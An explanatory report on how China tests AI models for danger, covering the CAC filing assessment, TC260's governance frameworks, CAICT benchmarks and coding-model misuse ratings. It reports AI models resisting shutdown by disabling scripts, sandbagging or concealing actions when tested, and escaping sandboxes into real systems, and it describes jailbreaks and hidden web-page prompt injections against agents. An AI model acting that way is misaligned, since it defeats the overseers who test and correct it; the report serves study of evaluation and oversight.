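# AI safety evaluation and risk assessment capacity in China

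## What it takes to test advanced AI for danger, and who does it in China

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, weak protections and harmful behaviour. In China, this work is done by regulators, standards committees, state-backed institutes, universities, AI companies and a few independent groups. They have recently focused much of their attention on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, must approve an AI service before its public launch, but nearly all other testing is voluntary.

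Testing before release matters in China because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that later finds a fault can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, though it could withdraw a model that ran only on its own servers.

### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including harmful tasks, when testers draw out its full ability. In biology, testers may check whether a model's help would bring a novice closer to making a weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), guided by over 100 experts, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out such help.

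A safeguard evaluation checks whether a model and the service around it refuse or block harmful use. The tester poses as a criminal, asks a coding model for attack software and counts the refusals. A major Chinese think tank with state ties tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against this kind of misuse, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes the newsletter, also evaluates models.

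A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted. Testers might give a model an ordinary task inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and watch whether it stays inside and reports its work truthfully. These tests are meant to catch behaviour such as sandbox escapes. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

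A good result on one kind of test does not imply a good result on the others. A model that refuses all dangerous requests may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them, and if its weights are public, a user can retrain it to stop refusing. A model with no tendency to deceive people can still help someone else deceive them.

### From a test score to a judgement of risk

A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. Suppose a model answers most questions on a difficult virology test. Whether that is dangerous depends on factors the score doesn't measure: who would want such help, whether they lack knowledge or laboratory skill, what the operator monitors, and how many people can access the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, accordingly lists system evaluations separately from the analysis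 of risk and effects on the world. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) places both within a wider process of identifying, analysing and mitigating risk.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a scheme that grades AI risks by the system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Testing a model mainly helps assess its level of intelligence, since the other two criteria depend on how the system is deployed.

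Failing to find a dangerous capability is also only weak evidence that a model is safe, in China as anywhere else. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been prompted badly or may have behaved differently because it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

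### What an evaluator needs

Five things limit what an evaluator can do: skilled staff, money, computing power, access to models and authority to act on the results.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, described the technical knowledge that evaluators need. They have to understand how the settings for generating text change a model's behaviour, how safety training affects its abilities, and how a benchmark loses its value once its questions leak into training data. Triolo argued that institutions gain this expertise by building large models, and that outsiders cannot easily match it. That gives developers and state laboratories an advantage, but it also means the best-qualified testers often have their own models to promote.

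Testers need money to hire those people and specialists in fields such as biology, and to pay for computing power. Long tests of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, use a lot of computation, and testers have to repeat them because results vary. Several people in the Chinese industry told Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the same collection, that American chip restrictions leave developers with fewer resources for testing. They have an interest in saying so, but the restrictions could plausibly have that effect.

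How thoroughly outsiders can test a model depends on their access to it. With an ordinary account, they can only send requests and read replies. If they have the model's weights, they can also study its internal activity and retrain it not to refuse requests, to see what it can do. Public weights give evaluators this access only after release, when a warning is too late to prevent people from copying the model. Evaluators usually need the developer's consent to test a model before release (pre-deployment access).

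Authority is the power to demand that access and to delay or stop a release. In China, the strongest technical evaluators appear to lack it. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab, the state-backed laboratory he considered perhaps the most technically capable, has any legal power to demand other developers' models before release. The CAC has legal power, but its assessments developed from efforts to control online content.

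### *Anquan*: safety and security in one word

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Translators choose between them by context, and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that official translators do not always choose consistently. In the official English version of President Xi Jinping's address to the 2026 conference, *Full text* (2026), he asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. A bilingual edition from the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), translates the same word as "safety".

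Chinese officials also group the dangers themselves together, so vocabulary is only part of the explanation. The Communist Party's most important meeting of 2024 called for oversight systems for AI safety and classed the subject with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of that year. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that TC260's non-binding AI safety framework of 2025 aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An English-speaking specialist would probably assign those aims to three different offices, but in China the CAC is involved in all of them because it regulates the internet and data as well as AI.

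A claim that a model has passed an *anquan* test can therefore mean very different things. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined the standard behind the compulsory assessment. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu answered with stock statements about government policy and named no programme. From the sample test questions, he inferred that the rules encourage such answers.

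Colville's trial was small, and he chose a topic on which he expected censorship, but it shows why passing the compulsory assessment is poor evidence about the risks of biological weapons or sabotage by AI agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* also supports this, describing China's first national AI security standards as concerned with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

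### How loss of control entered official language

In AI safety research, loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese officials adopted the phrase gradually. Sheehan believes that the standard formula, that AI must always remain under human control, first appeared in 2021 in ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in 2023. The formula stated an aim but did not explain how control might fail.

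In September 2024, TC260 published the first edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a non-binding guide to risks and countermeasures. According to The Straits Times, the framework did not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. It listed this risk among AI's indirect effects, alongside job losses and the electricity use of data centres, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

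Senior leaders spoke more generally in 2025. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos forum in January that a driver cannot step on the accelerator unless the brakes are under control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. In April Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In July Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed that session, warned more specifically of losing control through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference.

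In September 2025 TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle of its second framework. The drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and covered nuclear, biological and chemical misuse at greater length. Sheehan and Singer judged the changes significant but noted that political content had driven China's binding AI rules until then. According to Concordia AI, one official adviser, the think tank that tested coding models, saw less urgency. It ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

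The warnings grew more frequent in 2026. In May the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's version of the same Reuters report. In June Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). That source is an AI-generated summary, so his exact words are uncertain. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reported that on 8 July Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword".

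### Xi's speech of July 2026 and its readers

On 17 July 2026, Xi addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He urged his audience to take seriously both "inherent" risks, which the 2025 framework had traced to flaws in models, algorithms and data, and "secondary" risks, which arise from AI's effects on society. Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised it about future technologies in general.

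Some readers take the words at face value. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents them as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI, an American institute, campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has reason to welcome such a statement. Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested that Chinese leaders saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, but that those models are now not far behind. She left open whether the leaders' change was strategic or opportunistic.

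Others suspect that the real concern is still control over society. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from developers' priorities. His evidence comes from conversations with unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check it. Sheehan noted that Chinese policy writers have also used "loss of control" to mean a state losing control over technology or industrial systems going wrong. China's first technical document on generative AI emergencies dealt mainly with content. Arcesati pointed to an essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published a day before the speech, which suggested that human control broadly includes preserving human judgement and power.

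The disagreement arises partly because Triolo and Lu were weighing what leaders say, while Graylin was describing what regulators and companies do. Later official statements make it harder to read the leaders' words as purely political. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to The Standard. On 14 September TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drafted under CAC guidance, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The preface describes signs that AI is already accelerating its own improvement and asks whether its speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control, a worry that censorship does not explain. Still, these are warnings and guidance, and Graylin's account of what regulators check may well be right. China has begun to draft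 a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which would be a firmer sign of change.

### The bodies that test

China has no single counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluate models for their governments. Triolo described a distributed network instead. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025, represents that network abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it China's "self-described counterpart" to such institutes. This section also covers the British and American evaluators because they test Chinese models.

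| Body | Kind of body | Are its tests compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Government regulator | Yes, before a service's public launch |
| TC260 | National standards committee under the CAC | Runs no tests; writes standards for the CAC's assessment |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank and testing body under the industry ministry | No |
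| CnAISDA | Network of institutions | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory that builds and evaluates models | No |
| Universities and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institutions | No |
| Chinese AI developers | Companies | Only those that the CAC's assessment requires |
| Concordia AI | Independent research organisation | No |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Foreign government evaluators | No, for Chinese developers |

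## The compulsory security assessment and the standards behind it

The CAC's power to stop a launch comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which it issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which officials take to include almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. A company can't lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public without completing this procedure, which officials call filing (备案, *bei'an*) rather than licensing.

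The Measures regulate services, not models. They do not cover a company that trains a model and uses it only in-house, or offers it only to people outside mainland China.

### One chatbot's route to approval

A company in China that has trained a language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first assess the service, or hire another firm to do so, using a document written by TC260. From February 2024 this document was TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard with the same design, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, but in practice companies have little choice about following it because reviewers use it to judge their filings.

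The company then sends its papers to the provincial office of the CAC, including the self-assessment report, the user agreement, the rules it gave to the people who labelled its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the papers and question the chatbot themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the case to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public register.

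A second company that builds an app on this registered model only has to register the app with its provincial office and show users the model's name and filing number. One assessment can therefore support many products, including some that the testers never considered.

The CAC counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. Each entry lists the model's name, the company, its province and the date. The register contains no test scores, so an outsider can see that a chatbot passed but not how well it did or which questions it failed.

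### What the self-assessment measures

The 31 risks in TC260-003 fall into five categories:

- content that violates "core socialist values" (eight risks, among them subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information);
- discrimination (nine);
- commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets (five);
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation (seven);
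- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice (two).

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 for every other risk. It also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse to answer and one of questions it should not refuse. It then tests the chatbot on random samples of the questions and compares the results with fixed pass marks.

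| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, screened by keyword | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, screened by a classifier (a model that sorts text) | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
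| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Under the requirement in the last row, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive subject. The bank of questions that the chatbot should answer has to cover China's political system, history and culture.

In general AI testing terms, the assessment is a safeguard evaluation plus a check on training data. The evaluation tests whether the chatbot produces forbidden content when asked. Some questions may involve serious dangers, since a request for bomb-making instructions would fall under terrorism. But no part of the assessment measures a model's full ability in biology or hacking, or how it behaves when working on its own as an agent.

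TC260-003 advises providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for these risks.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose the Hangzhou chatbot acceptably answers all 1,000 sampled questions. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such questions. At that rate, a service that answers ten million of them a day could still give 30,000 bad answers.

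The standard sets a 90% pass mark, so a chatbot can fail 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. That chatbot's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

Results for a single risk are weaker evidence still. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on a risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. Even if all ten answers were acceptable, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

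These figures also hold only if real users ask the same sort of questions as the testers. Someone who wants forbidden material will reword a request until the chatbot answers, then reuse the wording that worked. The company also wrote the questions and could have trained its model on similar ones. Adding more questions would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't remove either problem. And if the bank has no questions on virology, the test can't show whether the model can help someone make a virus more dangerous, however many other questions it answers safely.

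Officials close to the regulator have admitted part of this. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster CCTV that compliance testing still needed work. He wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC research body, described a system in which outside testers verify a company's self-assessment and regulators make spot checks. Such checks would make it harder for companies to overstate their own results, but would find new kinds of danger only if the outside testers went beyond the existing questions.

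### Three versions of the governance framework

TC260 deals with those other dangers mainly in its non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it has revised every September since 2024. Geopolitechs sees the annual revisions as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without issuing more binding rules. Xinhua named Wang's centre and Li's academy among the drafters of version 3.0.

The guidance can still lead to rules. Sheehan and Singer compared it to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expected China to turn its own framework into standards and regulations much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard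 for grading AI risks. Version 2.0 has five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European office that follows Chinese standards.

**Weapons.** TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse as a problem of dual-use technology: AI could reduce the expertise that a non-specialist needs to design or obtain such weapons. Version 2.0 focuses on how the knowledge gets into AI systems. It warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which terrorists might reach through systems that look up documents before they answer. Its remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. Such filtering may help, but a developer can't tell whether it has worked without testing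 the finished model, which the framework does not require.

In the opening principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls for work on agreed rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Four days before that version was released, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had raised the combination of AI and biology as a risk.

**Open weights.** Version 1.0 came closest to this subject in noting that a flaw in a foundation model spreads to the models built on it. Version 2.0 repeated the point and added that criminals could more easily train "malicious models" from open ones. Sheehan and Singer called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but they found its only countermeasure, a more thorough assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying.

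Version 3.0 gives a more precise account. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and nobody can send a fix to every copy. The drafters also criticised closed models, because the company alone designs the safety mechanisms and outsiders struggle to check them. The government has strong reasons not to restrict open weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes state support for them as a hedge against American chip restrictions and a way to bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries. It predicts that the government may introduce "tiered governance" to balance these benefits against the security risks.

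**Loss of control.** The first two versions described loss of control mainly as a future possibility. Version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence to the earlier scenario of AI that copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times. Version 3.0 also lists behaviour already reported in AI models. Some models refused to stop when told to and altered or disabled the script that would have shut them down. Others recognised that they were being tested and performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done. Some escaped a test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems outside it.

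The drafters placed this behaviour among the inherent flaws of models, alongside false answers and weak safeguards, and noted that it makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is a serious problem for the CAC's assessment. A bank of questions can expose a model's mistakes, but a model that recognises the test could answer every question acceptably and behave differently afterwards.

Framework 3.0 is still guidance. A company that ignored the framework's warnings about shutdown or concealed abilities would break no rule, and its chatbot could still pass the filing assessment.

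### The new working group and the standards for agents

Turning warnings into tests is now largely the task of a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, which TC260 announced on 20 March 2026. A group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies had previously done most of TC260's work on AI safety. The newsletter AI Safety in China gave the names of the new group's leaders. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. The four vice-chairs are:

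- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team;
- Wei Kai of CAICT, which runs voluntary safety tests for industry;
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security;
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

Several of these bodies test systems themselves, so the group has the expertise to write measurable requirements. Zhou and Wei also help set standards that could create demand for their own institutions' evaluations. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

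TC260's priorities for the year, published in April, include grading AI applications by risk, assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is, safety guardrails, data protection, services that imitate people, and agent safety. Most concern applications and the organisations that run them. TC260 did not list tests for dangerous knowledge of biology or chemistry.

Agents rose up the list partly because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. CNCERT warned that attackers could hide instructions in a web page and trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual", which described OpenClaw as a possible channel for misinformation. TC260 drafted a practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove OpenClaw safely. Safe use of a particular product is easier to specify than a test of how an agent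 behaves under pressure.

In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that goes further. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and leaves the final decision with the user, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters report. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike a GB/T standard, it would bind companies directly.

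Framework 3.0 suggests what such a standard might contain. Its appendix on agents recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when it retires, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews. These controls apply to an agent's surroundings, and an inspector could check them without knowing what the model can do. They would limit the damage from a misbehaving agent and would matter most if the agent were skilled enough to break through its restrictions, but only a capability evaluation could show whether a model has that skill.

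### Two newer laws and what they ask for

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version of that law to include a clause on AI. The clause commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. AI Safety in China took it as a sign of continued policy attention. The clause doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, though a later regulation could cite it as a legal basis.

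The export controls of October 2026 are closer to a regulation of models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, exporters would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a large model, such as its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

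- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compared the conditions with estimates from the research group Epoch AI. No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four recent Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters. The ranking condition is much vaguer because it covers overall performance, usage, training efficiency and safety, and the ministries didn't name a ranking body. A model could therefore come under export control because it ranked very high on a safety leaderboard.

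The commerce ministry gave safety as a reason for the controls. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a spokesperson cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. Some of the entries fit that aim. The ministries would ban the export of certain technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for AI tools that find software vulnerabilities above a set performance level. Someone would have to test whether a tool exceeds that level, which is the closest the proposal comes to a dangerous-capability test, but the requirement covers specialised technology and is meant to decide whether the exporter needs a licence.

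General-purpose models have no such test. The public comment period ended on 15 November 2026, and the prohibitions and licences were still only proposals in mid-November, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm JT&amp;N. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk describes a registration form that covers the recipient and the technology's code, user, purpose and level of secrecy, none of which requires evidence of what the model could help someone do. The ministries could ask for test results when they decide on licences under the final catalogue, but the published thresholds are based on size and rank, which are poor measures of danger.

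### Does regulating the service make up for testing mostly content?

The question bank supports Sheehan and Singer's view that political content has driven China's binding AI rules. Eight of its 31 risks are violations of core socialist values, including subversion and separatism, but it has no separate category for cyberattacks, weapons or agents that escape supervision. A company with limited staff will work hardest on the questions that determine whether it can launch.

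The best defence of the system is that most harm reaches people through a service. Fraud, leaked personal data and bad medical advice depend on how a company sets up its product, who can use it and how fast the company responds to complaints. The Interim Measures cover these matters both before and after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities, and officials can demand details of its training data and algorithms. A one-off test of the model alone, however sophisticated, would miss many of these problems.

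Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts believe their country already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance spread across several agencies. Some ask why the United States, which has no basic federal framework for AI, should lead the conversation on safety.

This defence is convincing for common harms but much weaker for rare and very large ones, because they don't always pass through a service that the CAC supervises. TC260's own drafters described models that broke out of test environments and into outside systems. A rule that applies when a service opens to the public comes too late for such cases. A company's private use of a powerful model in its own research also falls outside the filing rules.

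Open weights create the largest gap. The CAC can require the Hangzhou company to add keyword filters to its chatbot and monitor its users. Someone in another country who downloads the same model gets neither, and the assessment of the chatbot was never meant to cover that person.

The proposed export rules would leave most of this gap open. They reverse the CAC's distinction between service and model: installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, but using it through an app or online interface would not. However, technology that is already public is exempt, and the commerce ministry has suggested automatic authorisation for open-source releases. A Chinese developer that publishes a powerful model's weights may therefore have to register the release or obtain an automatic licence, without anyone having to test what an attacker could do with the model.

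## CAICT's voluntary safety tests for industry

The CAC's assessment checks whether a public chatbot gives acceptable answers, but it barely examines what an attacker could do with the underlying model. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, runs voluntary tests that partly address this. CAICT can't block a launch, but it influences the rules through its research and a vice-chair's seat on TC260's AI safety working group. It is also a member of CnAISDA.

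CAICT has evaluated AI systems for outside companies since 2018. By March 2024 it had examined more than 60 large models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes. That count includes tests of general ability and service maturity. CAICT released the first results of a dedicated safety test, the AI Safety Benchmark, in April 2024.

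### How the benchmark works

CAICT built the benchmark with a committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that it leads. The question bank holds 400,000 Chinese-language questions across text, images and video. By August 2024 CAICT had sorted them into three groups:

- social ethics, which includes discrimination, insults, public morality, and mental and physical health;
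- data security, which covers personal privacy and company secrets;
- "bottom lines and red lines", which covers politically sensitive and illegal content.

Much of this overlaps with the CAC's list of 31 risks. A less familiar heading under social ethics is "AI consciousness", which includes "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". The survey could not establish what these items measure. They may count answers in which a model asks for rights or expresses hostility to people. If so, they would be poor evidence of whether a model would resist being shut down during a task, because they would measure what it writes in reply to a question.

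In the first round, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and one American model, Meta's Llama 2. The questions covered 12 categories, with an average of about 600 per category. The CAC's assessment requires only 20 to 50 questions per risk, so CAICT's results for a single category are statistically more reliable.

CAICT gave each model two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts the questions that it refuses to answer. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions well, refuses 20 and answers 10 badly scores 70% for responsibility and 90% for safety. The difference between the two scores is the refusal rate. A model that refused every question would score 100% for safety and 0% for responsibility, so a buyer needs both scores to tell whether a safe model is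 also useful.

In August 2024 CAICT added attacks to its safety tests. Some were jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. Others were prompt injections, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model processes.

### Why companies enter

Several experts interviewed for the survey said that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps them sell their products. In March 2024, for example, a Chinese technology site announced that Baidu's cloud division had passed a CAICT evaluation of knowledge management at the "highest level". That evaluation did not cover dangerous capabilities, but companies can use a safety certificate to market their products in the same way.

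The AIIA gives CAICT a pool of companies to recruit for its tests. The alliance had more than 500 members by 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. It has gathered signatures for voluntary safety commitments. CAICT advertises for participants before a round of tests. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI, credits the alliance with bringing companies in.

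CAICT does not attribute the benchmark's scores to named companies, which makes entering less risky. Companies can advertise their certificates if they do well and fix faults privately if they do badly. This probably attracts more models than a public ranking would. It also means that customers hear mainly about the successes, and that companies with weak models face little outside pressure to improve them. Companies that expect to fail can choose not to enter.

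### Regular rounds on changing subjects

CAICT has kept its benchmark going, unlike the developers of some other Chinese safety benchmarks. Ding checked three that were launched in 2023 and 2024 for ChinAI's *Abandoned?* in mid-2025. He found that the developers of SuperCLUE-Safety had last updated its code page in January 2024, and that the page for Flames, from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. CAICT, however, was publishing new results every quarter.

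The subjects of the tests changed from round to round. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against various attacks. The results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state false or unsupported things. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that all 15 models in a CAICT hallucination test had rates above 10%, though the rates varied widely. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, puts the rate for multimodal models above 30%.

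Such errors matter a great deal in a hospital or a bank but very little to someone planning an attack. Ding initially concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew that judgement because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models.

CAICT tests regularly, but its results are hard to compare with those of other institutions. In January 2026, it acknowledged that the industry had no agreed safety benchmark and that evaluators used different methods, data and measures. It blamed this partly on the lack of a scheme for leading and smaller companies to build tests together. Until such a scheme exists, a certificate mainly shows that a product met CAICT's own criteria.

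### Fifteen coding models

The tests that Ding had missed are CAICT's most informative work on misuse. In July 2025, CAICT released risk ratings for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It published the full results that November. Most of the models were Alibaba's, so the overall results depend heavily on one company's products.

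CAICT looked for two kinds of failure. A malfunction is an error such as faulty code, and misuse means helping someone write malware. Concordia AI describes three kinds of task:

- **Text to code.** The tester asks in ordinary language for a program. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- **Code to code.** The tester supplies a program and asks the model to rewrite it for a malicious purpose. The models resisted 53.7% of the time.
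- **Code to text.** The model turns code into a written description. CAICT found errors here too but judged the scope for misuse to be smaller.

When testers used more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

The text-to-code figures understate the risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 32.7% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would have about an 86% chance of getting working attack code at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one request may refuse similar ones, but a patient attacker would also learn from each refusal.

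These tests combine two of the three kinds of evaluation. The refusal rates measure safeguards, while the figure for working code also partly reflects capability, since a model that complies but lacks the skill would produce code that fails. CAICT warned that coding models could enable widespread autonomous cyberattacks, but its three tasks don't test for that, because each involves producing or explaining code rather than finding a target and breaking into it.

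CAICT assigned the four risk levels under its own classification framework. Neither ChinAI nor Concordia AI explains how test results were converted into levels, so their readers can't tell how much worse a high-risk model did than a medium-risk one, or whether errors and malware counted equally.

Because the models' weights are open, CAICT could download and test them without anyone's permission, so voluntary entry is less of a limitation for such models. But users can also retrain open models, so CAICT's refusal rates apply only to the versions their developers released, and a determined attacker would probably get fewer refusals.

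### Sensitive material in a model's reasoning

CAICT also worked with Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, to test DeepSeek's R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. CAICT and Ant found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI.

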